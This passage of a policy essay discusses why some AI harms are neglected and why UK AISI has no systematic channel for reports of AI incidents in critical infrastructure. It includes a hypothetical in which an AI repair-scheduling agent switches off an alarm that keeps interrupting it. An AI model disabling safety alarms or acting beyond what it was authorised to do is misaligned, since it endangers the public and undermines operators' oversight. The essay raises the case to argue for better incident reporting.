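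Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest similar reasons for the neglect. They argue that companies deal first with harms that the law covers or that would put customers off, and that academics choose problems that are easy to measure and tend to follow the industry's interests. They say this explanation rests heavily on their own perception, and nobody has tested which reason matters most. Strauss and colleagues also blame a focus on catastrophic risks from future AI, but their paper count can't show why researchers made their choices.

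A lack of contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is probably a weaker explanation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measures how easily one author can reach another through a network of researchers. Within five links, an author could reach 16.9% of authors in the other field and, on average, 19.3% of those in their own. By seven links, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The fields are somewhat separate, but not enough to explain why almost nobody at the main conferences studies deskilling.

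Responsibility for studying some of these harms is also unclear. A hospital regulator has an obvious reason to study medical chatbots, but it is harder to say who should study teenagers' dependence on chatbot companions. A health department knows about dependence, an AI institute knows about the model, and each could reasonably expect the other to lead.

### Incidents in critical infrastructure

In March 2026, a British parliamentarian raised a gap in information about critical infrastructure, asking in a written question how UK AISI received systematic information about incidents involving autonomous or adaptive AI systems in services such as power and water. The question concerned what the institute could learn from such incidents about AI evading human control.

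Narayan (2026), answering for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that UK AISI worked closely with AI developers, had found many weaknesses that they fixed before release, and shared its insights with government departments. He also mentioned the Alignment Project. The question was about information coming in to UK AISI, but he didn't name any way for the companies that run power stations or water systems to report incidents to it.

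This is good evidence that UK AISI had no systematic reporting channel that the minister was willing to name, but the institute may still receive some reports. Operators may report failures to their own regulators or to the National Cyber Security Centre, which could pass them on, or the government may have a secret arrangement.

UK AISI's contact with developers can't replace reports from operators. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs, and the agent switches off an alarm that keeps interrupting its work. An engineer notices and switches the alarm back on. Nobody loses power, so the company treats it as a minor fault, and the model's developer may never hear about it. UK AISI would want to know, because its testers look for this kind of unauthorised action in the laboratory, and it would learn far more from ten such reports from different companies than from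 one.

A lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason for this gap, since a reporting form and a few analysts would cost little compared with Britain's new £70 million centre for critical infrastructure. The operators have the data, but they may fear that reporting it will reveal a weakness to attackers or lead to a fine. Prestige may also play a small part, because running a reporting system produces few papers.

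The lack of a responsible body seems to matter most. UK AISI concentrates on the most advanced models, while the question also covered simpler systems that learn from data, such as software that predicts electricity demand. An energy regulator knows how power cuts happen but may not recognise a pattern in how AI agents misbehave. The National Cyber Security Centre deals with attacks, and the alarm example did not involve one.

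The government's October plan for responding to incidents involving AI agents could close part of the gap. It would need to cover near misses as well as serious failures, or the electricity company would still have no reason to report the alarm. The American requirement for developers to report security incidents is similarly limited, because developers can't report incidents that their customers don't tell them about.

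In Britain, one body could receive the reports, remove the operators' names and send the technical details to UK AISI. The National Cyber Security Centre is a plausible choice because it already advises organisations on cyber threats. Operators would be more willing to report near misses if regulators couldn't use a prompt, honest report to fine them. This protection would still need an exception for serious negligence, and before the first report arrives, the government would have to decide who judges whether the exception applies.
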